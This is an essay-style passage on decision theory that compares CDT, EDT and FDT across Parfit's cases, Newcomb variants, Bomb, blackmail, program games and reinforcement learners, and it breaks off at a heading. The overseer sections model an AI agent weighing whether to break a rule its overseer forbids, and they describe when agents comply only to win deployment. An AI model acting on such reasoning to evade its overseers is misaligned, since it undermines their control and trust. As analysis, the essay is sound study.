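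The example is meant to show that acting on a motive can be irrational even when it is rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. While the robber is in the house, the man has good reason to become insane and stay that way, but his acts are still irrational.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interest. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replies by changing the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then doesn't have to do anything crazy to convince the robber. If he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he gains nothing, but Gauthier has to call the burning rational because it comes from a useful disposition. Both philosophers would tell the man to take the drug and disagree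 only about how to judge what he does next.

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among the people who had ideas similar to FDT, but FDT doesn't have this problem. The robber leaves because threats won't get the safe opened, and he doesn't care what happens to the manuscripts. No good outcome depends on the choice to burn them, even through what the robber expects, so an FDT agent has no reason to do it.

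Another of Parfit's examples is harder for FDT. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide what they are disposed to do. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other makes himself ignore all threats, so that threatening him is pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless she gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to refuse, even though it was sensible to become someone who would refuse.

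Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational. He later said that we needn't stick to a disposition once we know that acquiring it made our lives worse. Parfit answered by supposing that the disposition had already saved the man's life once, so that it had done him more good than harm. Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should keep the coconut and die. FDT seems to imply the same, provided that the threats depend on how he would respond and such lapses are rare enough.

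### Paying the driver

In Parfit's original desert case, the stranded man cannot lie convincingly and never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Both he and the driver can see that he won't pay her for the rescue once he is safely home, so she leaves him in the desert. Deciding to pay would get him home, but Parfit argues that he can't make that decision, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do.

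Yudkowsky and Soares use a version called Parfit's hitchhiker, in which the agent will die unless a driver takes it to the city. The driver wants $1,000 on arrival and can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay. For the agent, death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A CDT agent that has reached the city won't pay, because paying no longer causes anything good. An EDT agent won't pay either, because it already knows it is in the city, so paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer. The driver usually foresees this and leaves both agents to die. An FDT agent pays, so it usually gets a lift.

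The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 when it sees both boxes full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. If the predictor is also 99% accurate, and an agent that finds box B empty takes the $1,000, the payoffs are as follows.

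| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets the lift or the full box and gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent gets the lift or the full box and keeps the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent gets no lift or an empty box B | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Average for agents who would give up the $1,000 | −$10,990 | $990,010 |
| Average for agents who would keep it | −$990,000 | $11,000 |

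Every figure in the right-hand column is $1,001,000 higher than the figure to its left, so the two problems differ only in their starting point. In both, the disposition to give up the $1,000 is worth $979,010 on average. A CDT or EDT agent would pay up to that much, before the driver reads its intentions, for a device that forced it to keep its word.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts heavily against both theories. They expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, whereas CDT tells agents to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. They also point out that we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. It would be odd, they add, to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her in case she adopted it and did worse.

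Parfit would deny that a theory fails by giving this kind of advice. Advice to become trustworthy is good if becoming trustworthy is good for you. He also reports an argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, which carries over to CDT and FDT. If CDT is true, then FDT is false, and if CDT is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends. So we can't establish FDT by showing that CDT recommends it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need CDT to recommend FDT, though. They propose self-endorsement as a test for any theory, and a causal theorist can reply that a theory of rational choice doesn't have to pass it.

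The test also needs limits. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent's name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie. Every sensible theory would advise us to acquire this belief if we could, but it would still be false. Defenders of FDT can set the demon aside because he rewards a belief, not a choice. They can't dismiss the hitchhiker case for this reason, because the driver cares only whether she will get her money. The hitchhiker case is therefore much better evidence than the demon that something is wrong with CDT and EDT.

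Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the difference comes from how the stories are told, or from people's feeling that they would be betraying someone who saved their life. We could check this by having the driver ask the agent to burn the $1,000 instead of paying it. The figures in the table would stay the same, so anyone who thinks the agent should pay the money but not burn it was probably moved by gratitude or by the promise.

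### The bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case called Bomb, in which FDT's advice looks much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, then put the bomb in Left if the simulated agent took Right, and put nothing there if it took Left. She wrote a note saying that she predicted Right, and her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

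CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

The case depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw two harmless boxes, it would have taken Left, so an FDT agent could follow the rule "take Left unless there is a bomb in it" and lose nothing. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* words the case more carefully, so that the prediction is about what the agent does when it sees a bomb in the Left box. An agent that would take Right on seeing the bomb will then almost always see one and pay $100, while an agent that would still take Left will almost never see one.

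Let *L* be the value of the agent's life in dollars. The expected losses are

- disposed to take Left: L × 10⁻²⁴
- disposed to take Right: almost exactly $100

so the disposition to take Left is better unless *L* is above $10²⁶. Out of a trillion trillion agents with that disposition, about one burns to death and the rest keep their $100.

MacAskill nevertheless says that FDT does very poorly at getting utility here, on any precise version of that standard. He is right if we count only agents that see a bomb, since those that take Left die and those that take Right lose $100. If we count every agent the predictor simulated, FDT agents do better. The two sides count different agents, so payoffs don't settle this case or the termite blackmail.

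The critics' main evidence is that the choice itself, burning to death to save $100 when you can see the bomb, seems plainly wrong. MacAskill supports this judgement with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

Defenders of FDT compare the unlucky agent to a gambler who accepted a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and lost. The loss doesn't show that he was wrong to bet. A critic will answer that the gambler can't take his bet back, whereas the agent can still take the other box. But an agent that would take the other box on seeing the bomb never had those favourable odds, because the predictor would have foreseen this and put the bomb in Left. If the predictor were infallible, an agent disposed to take Left would never find a bomb in it.

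The critic thinks the defender is mistakenly choosing a policy when it is too late to have one, while the defender thinks the critic is ignoring how the agent came to face a bomb.

A drawback of Guaranteed Payoffs is that it also requires the agent in the city to keep the $1,000 instead of paying the driver, and the agent with transparent boxes to take both. Someone who thinks an agent should pay the driver but take Right in Bomb can't defend both verdicts with this principle. She could point to the stakes, since the agent gives up $1,000 in one case and its life in the other, but she would then need a theory of why the size of a guaranteed loss changes what the agent should do.

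### How much is a verdict worth?

Predictor scenarios can therefore supply two kinds of evidence. Payoff evidence is how much agents with a given theory or disposition receive. Verdict evidence is a considered judgement that some choice in the scenario is right or wrong. FDT's supporters rely mostly on payoff evidence in Parfit's hitchhiker, and its critics rely mostly on verdict evidence in Bomb.

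DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that we can choose a decision theory by how much it wins. DiGiovanni also doubts that we can choose one by whether its verdicts seem right. He imagines a friend who plays a dice game because playing seems right, and then picks probabilities that make the game look profitable. This is backwards, because the friend should have used the probabilities to decide whether to play. DiGiovanni thinks people make the same mistake when they start with the choices that seem right and look for a decision theory to fit them.

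He argues that to judge that an agent should take Right is to judge that it has decisive reasons to take Right. Any support for this verdict comes from those reasons, so the verdict adds nothing to them. A verdict can still help us find reasons we hadn't thought of, but we should then ask whether those reasons are convincing on their own.

FDT's critics can still use Bomb. One of DiGiovanni's examples of a convincing reason is that an act would certainly cause better consequences than the alternative, which is very close to Guaranteed Payoffs. But the horror of the fire shouldn't count for anything extra. His argument also weakens the support for FDT. Many people believe that one should cooperate with an identical twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and some of them accept FDT's picture of an agent as an algorithm because it gives that answer. DiGiovanni would want independent reasons for thinking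 that an agent is an algorithm.

Verdicts may deserve more weight. Suppose someone finds Guaranteed Payoffs obvious but is then quite sure that she should pay the driver. It seems sensible for her to become less confident in the principle even before she can say what is wrong with it, because she may be responding to a reason she hasn't put into words. Philosophers commonly work this way, adjusting principles and verdicts to fit each other. DiGiovanni replies that this treats the verdict as a prediction about hidden reasons, and that predictions need a track record. Verdicts about predictors have none, because nobody has ever checked a set of them against the right answers.

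That reply is strong against anyone who uses a verdict as a prediction, but less convincing against someone who regards "don't take the box with the bomb in it" as a basic judgement, just as DiGiovanni regards some reasons as basic. If a general principle can be convincing without further support, it isn't clear why a judgement about a particular case never can be.

Some verdicts also depend less than others on the incidental details of the scenario. The verdict about the driver may depend on gratitude, which the version with burnt money could test. The verdict about Bomb doesn't seem to depend on death or fire, since most people who now say "Right" would presumably still say so if taking Left with a bomb in it cost $1,000,000 instead. Bomb is therefore evidence against FDT as a theory of which act is rational, but only for people willing to accept what the same principle implies about the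 driver.

### Rational acts and good programs

The 2026 blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues mainly that FDT is too underspecified to recommend anything, but also objects to the choices FDT is supposed to recommend, including taking Left in Bomb. It adds an example that combines the worst features of Bomb and the hitchhiker. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time works out whether you will painfully cut off your own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. She wakes you only if she expects you will. On FDT, you should cut off your leg when the day comes, even though you have already been awake for thirty years.

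Nearly all agents who follow FDT suffer for it in this case, whereas almost none do in Bomb. The hitchhiker case is similar, since nearly all the agents who would pay the driver end up paying. It has the same structure as this case, with the lift in place of waking up and $1,000 in place of a leg. So anyone who says that FDT is wrong to recommend giving up the leg but right to recommend paying the driver has to find a difference between the cases other than how much the agent loses.

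According to the post, decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. It says that something like FDT might describe the dispositions that are good to have, but that this is a separate subject. Suppose a reliable predictor blackmails only people who would pay $100 to stop him from ruining their lives. Everyone can agree that it's better to be someone who wouldn't pay, but the post says that a person already facing the threat should still pay.

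One reader protested that this wins the argument by defining the subject. The objection has some force, because Yudkowsky and Soares want to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory endorses, and announcing a different use of the word doesn't refute them. But the distinction is reasonable, and MacAskill had complained in 2019 that they hadn't observed it. He couldn't tell whether they meant FDT to assess acts, agents or decision procedures. In his chess analogy, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. A theory of what counts as success therefore needn't be a theory of how to achieve it.

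*On Functional Decision Theory* describes how FDT conflates whether a disposition is good with whether a choice is rational. Schwarz points out that an FDT agent looking at a full transparent box asks what would be the case if FDT recommended taking both boxes, rather than what would happen if it took both. This supposition covers every FDT agent in that situation, including past ones. The question is natural for someone judging the theory, but it is less obvious that an agent with $1,001,000 in front of it should ask it.

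All sides think that one should become the kind of agent that pays the driver, and bind oneself if necessary. The rest of the dispute is about more than whether to call the payment "rational", because the agent in the city still has to pay or walk away, and the theories imply opposite answers about which it should do.

Another reader's reply to a defender of FDT shows how much depends on which acts are available. Their example was someone who would steal from an employer if she hired him. If he can decide to follow FDT before she decides whether to hire him, the reader said, he can presumably also find other ways to bind himself not to steal, and CDT will recommend doing so. Similarly, if a program can rewrite itself, acquiring a new disposition is one of its available acts, and CDT recommends it whenever it would cause better predictions. CDT agents do badly in the hitchhiker case only if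 they can't change themselves in time.

### Choosing a design

Someone who designs an agent always chooses its disposition. If a predictor examines the agent's program after she installs it, her act causes the prediction, and CDT, EDT and FDT then recommend the same design. An agent that pays drivers does $979,010 better on average than one that doesn't, so she should build one that pays. She can compare designs by their average results, like the policy-maker who chooses a theory for a population.

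The same reasoning applies to Bomb. If the designer trusts the stated error rate and values the agent at less than $10²⁶, she should build it to take Left even when it sees a bomb there. A causal theorist can do this and still take Right herself if she ever faces the boxes, because building an agent and choosing a box are different choices made at different times. The objection that taking Left is crazy is much less compelling when applied to her design, which will save $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Bomb therefore gives FDT's critics some evidence about which acts are rational but hardly any about which agents to build.

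A causal theorist would not necessarily install FDT itself. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, under CDT, agents should change how they handle future problems but keep using CDT in problems already under way. Suppose one predictor filled its boxes last week, after modelling the designer and working out which program she would write. Another will fill its boxes next week, after reading the finished code. A CDT designer wants her program to take both boxes from the first predictor and one from the second. An FDT designer wants it to take one box from each, so the theories agree about design only when the program is designed before the prediction is made.

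The designer must also leave the program alone. If she can step in when the agent reaches the city, and would do so to save $1,000, a competent driver will expect this and refuse the lift. Gauthier saw the same problem with threats. A person who ignores all threats except disastrous ones may be less well protected than someone who ignores them all, because others can work out which threats will succeed.

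The cost of keeping such an exception depends on the case. In Bomb, an agent that takes Right whenever it sees a bomb loses $100 nearly every time. That loss may be worth accepting, because nobody could verify an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. If the agent is worth $1,000,000, taking Right is the better design when the predictor errs more than about once in 10,000 cases. The hitchhiker's case depends much less on the predictor's accuracy. If the agent's life is again worth $1,000,000, a design that pays the driver does better as long as she is right slightly more than half the time.

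## Which of these scenarios do AI agents meet with overseers and other AIs?

The best design for an AI agent depends on who will be predicting its behavior and what those predictors respond to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face Newcomb-like problems often, because programmers who act on forecasts of what their system will do are themselves predictors. People face milder versions of these problems. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that an employer hires applicants she expects to work hard. She can't first run a copy of an applicant through a month of work, but an AI agent's overseer can do almost exactly that with a copy of the agent.

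### An overseer who predicts compliance

Suppose an AI agent does some of a firm's purchasing, and a rule forbids it to buy from suppliers the firm hasn't vetted. Breaking the rule would gain the agent 10 units of whatever it values, and being deployed across the whole firm would gain it 100. The overseer deploys an agent firm-wide only if she predicts it will comply. She has already decided whether to deploy this one, but it doesn't know her decision when it places its order.

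| | Overseer predicted compliance | Overseer predicted a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 100 | 0 |
| Agent breaks the rule | 110 | 10 |

This is Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. If the overseer is right with probability R about both kinds of agent, the averages are

- complying: R × 100
- breaking the rule: (1 − R) × 100 + 10

so agents that comply do better when R is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy they average 90, and agents that break the rule average 20.

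An EDT agent complies if the overseer's forecasts are more than 55% accurate and it knows nothing about itself that reveals the forecast. An FDT agent complies above the same accuracy if the forecast comes from a good model of how it decides. If the overseer bases her forecast only on the reputation of the company that built the agent, the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure, and an FDT agent breaks the rule. A CDT agent breaks it however accurate she is, because her decision is already in the file and the order gains 10 either way.

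The overseer may recognize one kind of agent better than the other. Complying is then the better choice only if the percentage of compliant agents she deploys exceeds the percentage of non-compliant agents she deploys by more than 10 points. This threshold is 10/100, the same ratio of small prize to large that decided which theory the policy-maker should promote. If she deploys 60% of compliant agents and 40% of the others, complying is the better choice. If she is so strict that she deploys 5% of compliant agents and none of the others, complying is worth 5 and breaking the rule is worth 10, so agents have no incentive to comply.

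Most rules for AI agents apply after deployment, and this changes what EDT recommends. An agent that can break a rule only after it is deployed already knows what the overseer predicted, like a hitchhiker who has reached the city. If the overseer predicts correctly with probability R, an agent disposed to comply averages 100 × R and one disposed to break the rule averages 110 × (1 − R), so the disposition to comply is better when R is above about 52.4%. But a deployed EDT agent compares 110 for breaking the rule with 100 for complying, and breaks it. Only the FDT agent still complies. An overseer can therefore rely on the higher average to give an EDT agent a reason to comply only while the agent doesn't know her decision.

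A designer can also make the agent dislike breaking rules. If the dislike outweighs the gain of 10, all three kinds of agent comply, and the overseer doesn't need to know which theory they follow. The example separates the theories only because the agent wants to do something its overseer forbids.

### An overseer who rejects causal reasoners

Now suppose the overseer reads the agent's code to find out how it decides. She rejects every agent that follows CDT and deploys all the others. A CDT agent gets 10 if it breaks the rule and nothing if it complies. An EDT or FDT agent that knows her policy will break the rule and get 110, because she will deploy it either way. The CDT agent couldn't have avoided rejection by choosing differently, so its lower payoff isn't evidence about how well it chooses.

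A designer who expects to meet this overseer still has a good reason not to install CDT. Suppose that 20% of overseers reject CDT agents on sight, and the other 80% predict what the agent will do with 90% accuracy and make their decision before it acts, without revealing it. A CDT agent then averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18. An FDT agent that knows which overseer it faces averages 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 110 = 94. The difference is 76, of which 56 comes from overseers who predict the agent's actions and 20 from those who check its theory. The designer should count all 76, but only the 56 can be evidence about the choices CDT recommends, and a causal theorist will dispute even that for the same reasons as in Newcomb's problem.

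It may be hard to tell whether an overseer who reads an agent's reasoning is only predicting what the agent will do or is punishing it for its decision procedure. We could find out by showing her a CDT agent that reliably complies, perhaps because it dislikes breaking rules. She is predicting conduct if she deploys it, and punishing the procedure if she rejects it while agreeing that it would have complied.

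Suppose a compliant agent is worth 50 to an overseer and a rule-breaker is worth −200. She should deploy any agent that is more than 80% likely to comply, and she gives up 50 each time she turns away one that she knows would comply. This loss is some reason to expect that few overseers would turn such agents away.

But overseers may not be able to test every agent closely. Suppose reading an agent's theory is cheap, testing its conduct is expensive, and only 30% of CDT agents comply. An overseer who deploys an untested CDT agent then loses 125 on average (0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 200 = −125), so she rejects them all, including the 30% that would have complied. Employers do something similar when they ignore applicants without a degree. The compliant CDT agents are treated much as they would be by an overseer hostile to CDT, although this one only wants to save money. So an ordinary overseer, and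 not just a demon, can penalize an agent for its decision procedure.

### Reasons for a CDT agent to comply

CDT agents break the rule in the original example because nothing they do can affect the overseer's decision, but in longer dealings their actions often can. Suppose the overseer watches what the agent does and decides each month whether to keep deploying it. A breach gains the agent 10 now but may lose it 100 next month, so a CDT agent complies if the breach raises its chance of losing the next deployment by more than 10 percentage points. For example, if there is an even chance of another month and the overseer notices 30% of breaches, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15. EDT and FDT agents can comply for the same reason, so their compliance here doesn't favour their theories over CDT. A CDT agent no longer has this reason to comply in a month that it knows is the last.

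A CDT agent that might be the predictor's simulation also has a causal reason to go along with the predictor, as Neal argued about Newcomb's boxes. Suppose the overseer makes her forecast by having a copy of the agent place the same order, and let *s* be the probability the agent gives to being the copy. If the agent cares about what happens to the real agent, and if the copy's order earns nothing for anyone, complying gains 100 with probability *s* and loses 10 with probability 1 − *s*. A CDT agent therefore complies if *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

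If the overseer runs one copy of every agent, half of all such orders are tests, and *s* should presumably be about a half. If she tests only one agent in ten and decides about the rest in some other way, 10 of every 110 orders are tests, which puts the CDT agent exactly at the break-even point. Both figures assume that an agent should consider itself equally likely to be any of the runs.

A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that CDT and FDT recommend the same act whenever the agent has accurate beliefs about which simulations of it may exist, apart from some special cases, such as a predictor who sometimes doesn't simulate. That is true of many stories about perfect simulation, but small changes to them are enough to end the agreement. If the overseer forecasts from records, or by reading the code without running it, there is no simulated copy that the agent could be.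 If the agent knows that it is the real one, *s* is zero and a CDT agent breaks the rule, while an FDT agent still complies. An agent that cares only about what happens in its own run also has no reason to win a deployment for another.

A second commenter objects that even FDT wouldn't pay a human Parfit's driver, because he relies on things like facial expressions and isn't running anything like the passenger's algorithm. This objection is much weaker when an overseer runs the agent's own program than when the overseer forecasts from a short questionnaire.

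### When the overseer keeps the score

Overseers also grade agents, and the overseer's own decision theory can then matter. Oesterheld (2019) studies "approval-directed" agents, whose only goal is to get the highest score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on the expected value of some utility function, the agent uses its decision theory to choose the act that will raise its score, and the overseer uses its own to work out how good that act was.

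Newcomb's boxes can illustrate this. Suppose the overseer never looks inside box B and scores each choice by its expected value according to EDT. One-boxing scores 990,000 and two-boxing scores 11,000. Even a CDT agent takes one box, because its choice causes its score. If the overseer instead uses CDT, giving box B the same probability of being full for either choice, two-boxing scores 1,000 more than one-boxing. Even an EDT agent then takes both boxes, as long as its choice is not evidence about which probability the overseer uses.

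If the overseer opens the box and scores the agent by the money it actually got, the agent's choice again depends on its own theory, so the EDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes both. When a graded agent takes one box, then, we can't infer that it follows EDT or FDT, because it may be a CDT agent with an EDT overseer.

### Blackmail between agents that can predict each other

Another AI may be able to predict an agent as well as an overseer can, and it may use its predictions to extort money from the agent. In the mechanical blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She is a perfect predictor and starts the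 program only if she expects the agent to pay.

Paying the termite blackmailer did nothing for the house, but here payment prevents the damage. CDT and EDT agents both pay, because the program is already running and paying $1,000 is much better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and blackmails them. An FDT agent would refuse, because when it imagines refusing, it imagines that she foresaw the refusal and never started the program. She does foresee it, so she doesn't blackmail the FDT agent.

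If the blackmailer makes mistakes, let *e* be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The average losses are

- agents that would pay: $1,000
- agents that would refuse: e × $1,000,000

so the disposition to refuse is better when *e* is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusers lose $900 on average, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agent refuses even while holding the letter. They go on to say that it would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. That seems to be a slip for 0.11%. At 0.011% refusers lose only $110 on average, while at 0.11% they lose $1,100.

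Some blackmailers may send the letter to everybody without making predictions. For the FDT agent, they have the same effect as prediction errors. If one blackmailer in 500 does this, refusers lose an average of $2,000 and the FDT agent should pay, unless it can tell which kind of blackmailer it faces. If the agent knows that a blackmailer is indiscriminate, all three theories recommend paying, because refusing wouldn't have deterred her.

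However, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses, so blackmail is only profitable if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. If she can't tell agents apart and more than about one in a thousand would refuse, she loses money on average by blackmailing them at random. The refusers then protect all the other agents, including the CDT agents that would have paid.

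We can work out what a blackmailer would do if people behaved differently only because she has aims. Newcomb's predictor gives away a million dollars for no stated reason, so we can't tell how she would respond. A blackmailer, a driver who wants her fare and an overseer who wants obedient agents are more like the other player in a game, who forms an expectation and makes the best response to it. If agents refuse to pay, a blackmailer who wants money will stop. One who enjoys punishing refusal will continue, but her scheme will no longer be profitable, so we would need some other reason to expect many like her.

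Thinking of predictors as players also makes the FDT agent's refusal less bizarre. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or leaves them both with nothing. A player known to reject anything under 40% will tend to get offers of 40%. Occasionally a proposer misjudges her and offers 20%, and she rejects it and gets nothing. She takes that loss to keep a reputation that usually gets her better offers. People have long disagreed about whether it is rational for her to reject the 20% once it has been offered, and a causal theorist will say it isn't unless it helps her in later games. So the comparison makes FDT's advice more familiar but doesn't prove it right.

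The blackmailer can adopt a policy too. If she is known to blackmail everyone regardless of what she predicts, the agent's best response is to pay, whereas if the agent is known to refuse regardless, her best response is not to blackmail it. In mechanical blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that she adapts to the agent. When two AIs can each read the other's code, no such stipulation settles which of them adapts.

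### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have a model of this situation. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program reads the other's source code and then picks an act for its owner. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a definition that Tennenholtz introduced in 2004: a pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. In symbols, if P and Q are the programs and u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs,

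u₁(P, Q) ≥ u₁(P′, Q) and u₂(P, Q) ≥ u₂(P, Q′)

for all alternative programs P′ and Q′.

Suppose both players in the twin version of the Prisoner's Dilemma submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets $1,000,000. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1,000, so the original pair is a program equilibrium.

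CDT recommends this program to a player who expects the other player to submit it. Her submission causes the other program to cooperate, so she is choosing a design before the prediction rather than an act after it. But the definition does not favour cooperation. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can do better than defect against a program that ignores its input. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* points out that any equilibrium in fixed acts carries over to programs in this way.

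The program that cooperates only with its own text is a procedure-punishing predictor. It defects against a rival whose instructions differ only by one extra space, even though that rival would treat every other program exactly as it does. Its author still had a sensible motive, since comparing two texts is easy and nobody can fake a match. Like the overseer who lacks the resources to test conduct, a predictor with ordinary aims may respond to an agent's procedure because that is easier or safer than working out what the agent will choose.

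*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a less fragile kind of program, which cooperates if it can prove, within a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, that its opponent would cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues had shown that such programs can cooperate even when their texts differ. Real programs are rarely simple enough for such proofs, so the paper instead uses language models to read the opponent's code and estimate what it does. This method is practical, but it brings back the problem of the imperfect predictor, because a language model can misread code.

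Language models can also write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they played repeated games in which the two sides exchanged code before each program acted. The models wrote programs that parsed the opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it. So AI agents can already play a simple version of this game, at least in a laboratory.

Groups of agents may also have to coordinate without seeing each other's code. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten do. FDT agents that know they all reason alike will vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT agents won't unless they are already convinced that the others will. This slightly overstates the difficulty, because a CDT agent will vote if it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine will. But CDT gives it no reason to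 expect even that, whereas an FDT agent bases its expectation on its own decision.

### What learning agents do

AI agents acquire habits of choice in training, and these may resemble one decision theory or another. Developers don't usually write a theory into the agent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the results of an action depend on the learner's policy as well as on the action itself.

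Their everyday example is a self-driving car. Suppose it drives cautiously on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest. Other drivers can't tell which day is which, and caution turns out to be worth the extra travel time. But once cautious cars are common and known to be cautious, drivers start cutting in front of them, as some human drivers have reportedly done. The experiment measured the effect of driving cautiously while other drivers expected a mixture, which differs from the effect of being known as a cautious car.

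Their mathematical results concern learners that keep an estimate of the average reward from each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor knows *p* and forecasts one-boxing with the same probability. The large prize is 10 and the small one is 5. The average rewards are

- one-boxing: 10 × p
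- two-boxing: 10 × p + 5

An agent that always takes one box gets a reward of 10, and an agent that always takes both gets 5. But whatever *p* currently is, the learner finds that two-boxing gives 5 more than one-boxing, so it takes both boxes more often. This lowers *p* and with it the rewards of both actions. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates are accurate, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. In this problem, only two-boxing meets that condition. A learner that stops exploring too early may keep one-boxing because it never finds out the reward for two-boxing.

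The result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If she forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy, as in the usual story, the learner earns more from one-boxing and learns to take one box. The same learning method therefore acts like EDT with this predictor and like CDT with the other. If an overseer's forecast tracks only an agent's general tendencies, training on past rewards may teach the agent to break the rule, even though agents that never break it do better.

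Training copies of an agent against each other can have a similar effect. Suppose ten copies each decide whether to cooperate by giving up 1 point so that their partner gets 2, and the trainer scores each copy by its average result against the other nine. If five cooperate, each cooperator averages −0.11 and each defector 1.11. A trainer who reinforces whatever beats the group's average will therefore strengthen defection, even though every copy would average 1 if all ten cooperated and 0 if all ten defected. This calculation describes a very simple set-up, and training on a mixture of other tasks could easily outweigh the effect.

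Learners can also fail to settle on any policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death knows how likely the agent is to choose each city but can't predict the outcome of a random choice. The best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which gives the agent an even chance of survival. A common type of learner takes the action with the highest estimated value and only occasionally tries another, so it can't split its choices evenly. Death usually waits in the city the learner currently favours, which makes the other city start to look better. The learner therefore switches back and forth, much as the deliberating CDT agent does.

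*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) widens the range of tests. Its environments can respond to what the agent would do after any history, whereas Bell and colleagues' can respond only to what it would do if its latest observation had been different. For example, one environment keeps a copy of the learner and uses it to work out what the learner would do if its history were the same except that every reward had been zero. Such environments make it possible to build problems like Newcomb's Revenge as working software.

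More recently, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that chooses between whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't assign a sensible probability to every possibility. The agent judges each policy by the hypothesis that is worst for that policy, like the buyer who uses several sets of probabilities in the Adversarial Offer.

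In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability *p* of one-boxing and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. She forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the agent's average reward is

10 × [p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Raising *p* from 0 to 1 adds 20α − 11 to this, which is positive when α is above 0.55. The threshold is the same as in the overseer example because the prizes are again in the ratio of one to ten. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above.

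The experiment shows that the program works, but it barely tests learning or caution. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they say, it had nothing to learn. With the rules known, there was also no worst case to guard against. The agent did well because it considered how each policy would affect the forecast, which Bell and colleagues' learners don't do. Aryal and colleagues concede that an EDT agent would also take one box here, though they think for the wrong reason. They add that the same approach behaves optimally in Death in Damascus, but they give no figures.

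Their other experiments show the downside of caution. In one, the more rewarding of two options sometimes carries a risk of disaster. When 99% of worlds were dangerous, an ordinary agent that had estimated the danger at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the cautious agent. But when only 1% were dangerous, the cautious agent's median shortfall from the best possible result was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary agent with accurate beliefs.

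That experiment has no predictor, but caution can have odd results with overseers too. Suppose an agent can't rule out that its overseer has decided to reject everybody. Its worst-case payoff is then 0 for complying and 10 for breaking the rule. An agent that considers only the worst case breaks the rule, even if nearly all overseers predict behavior accurately and would have rewarded it for complying.

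### What language models answer

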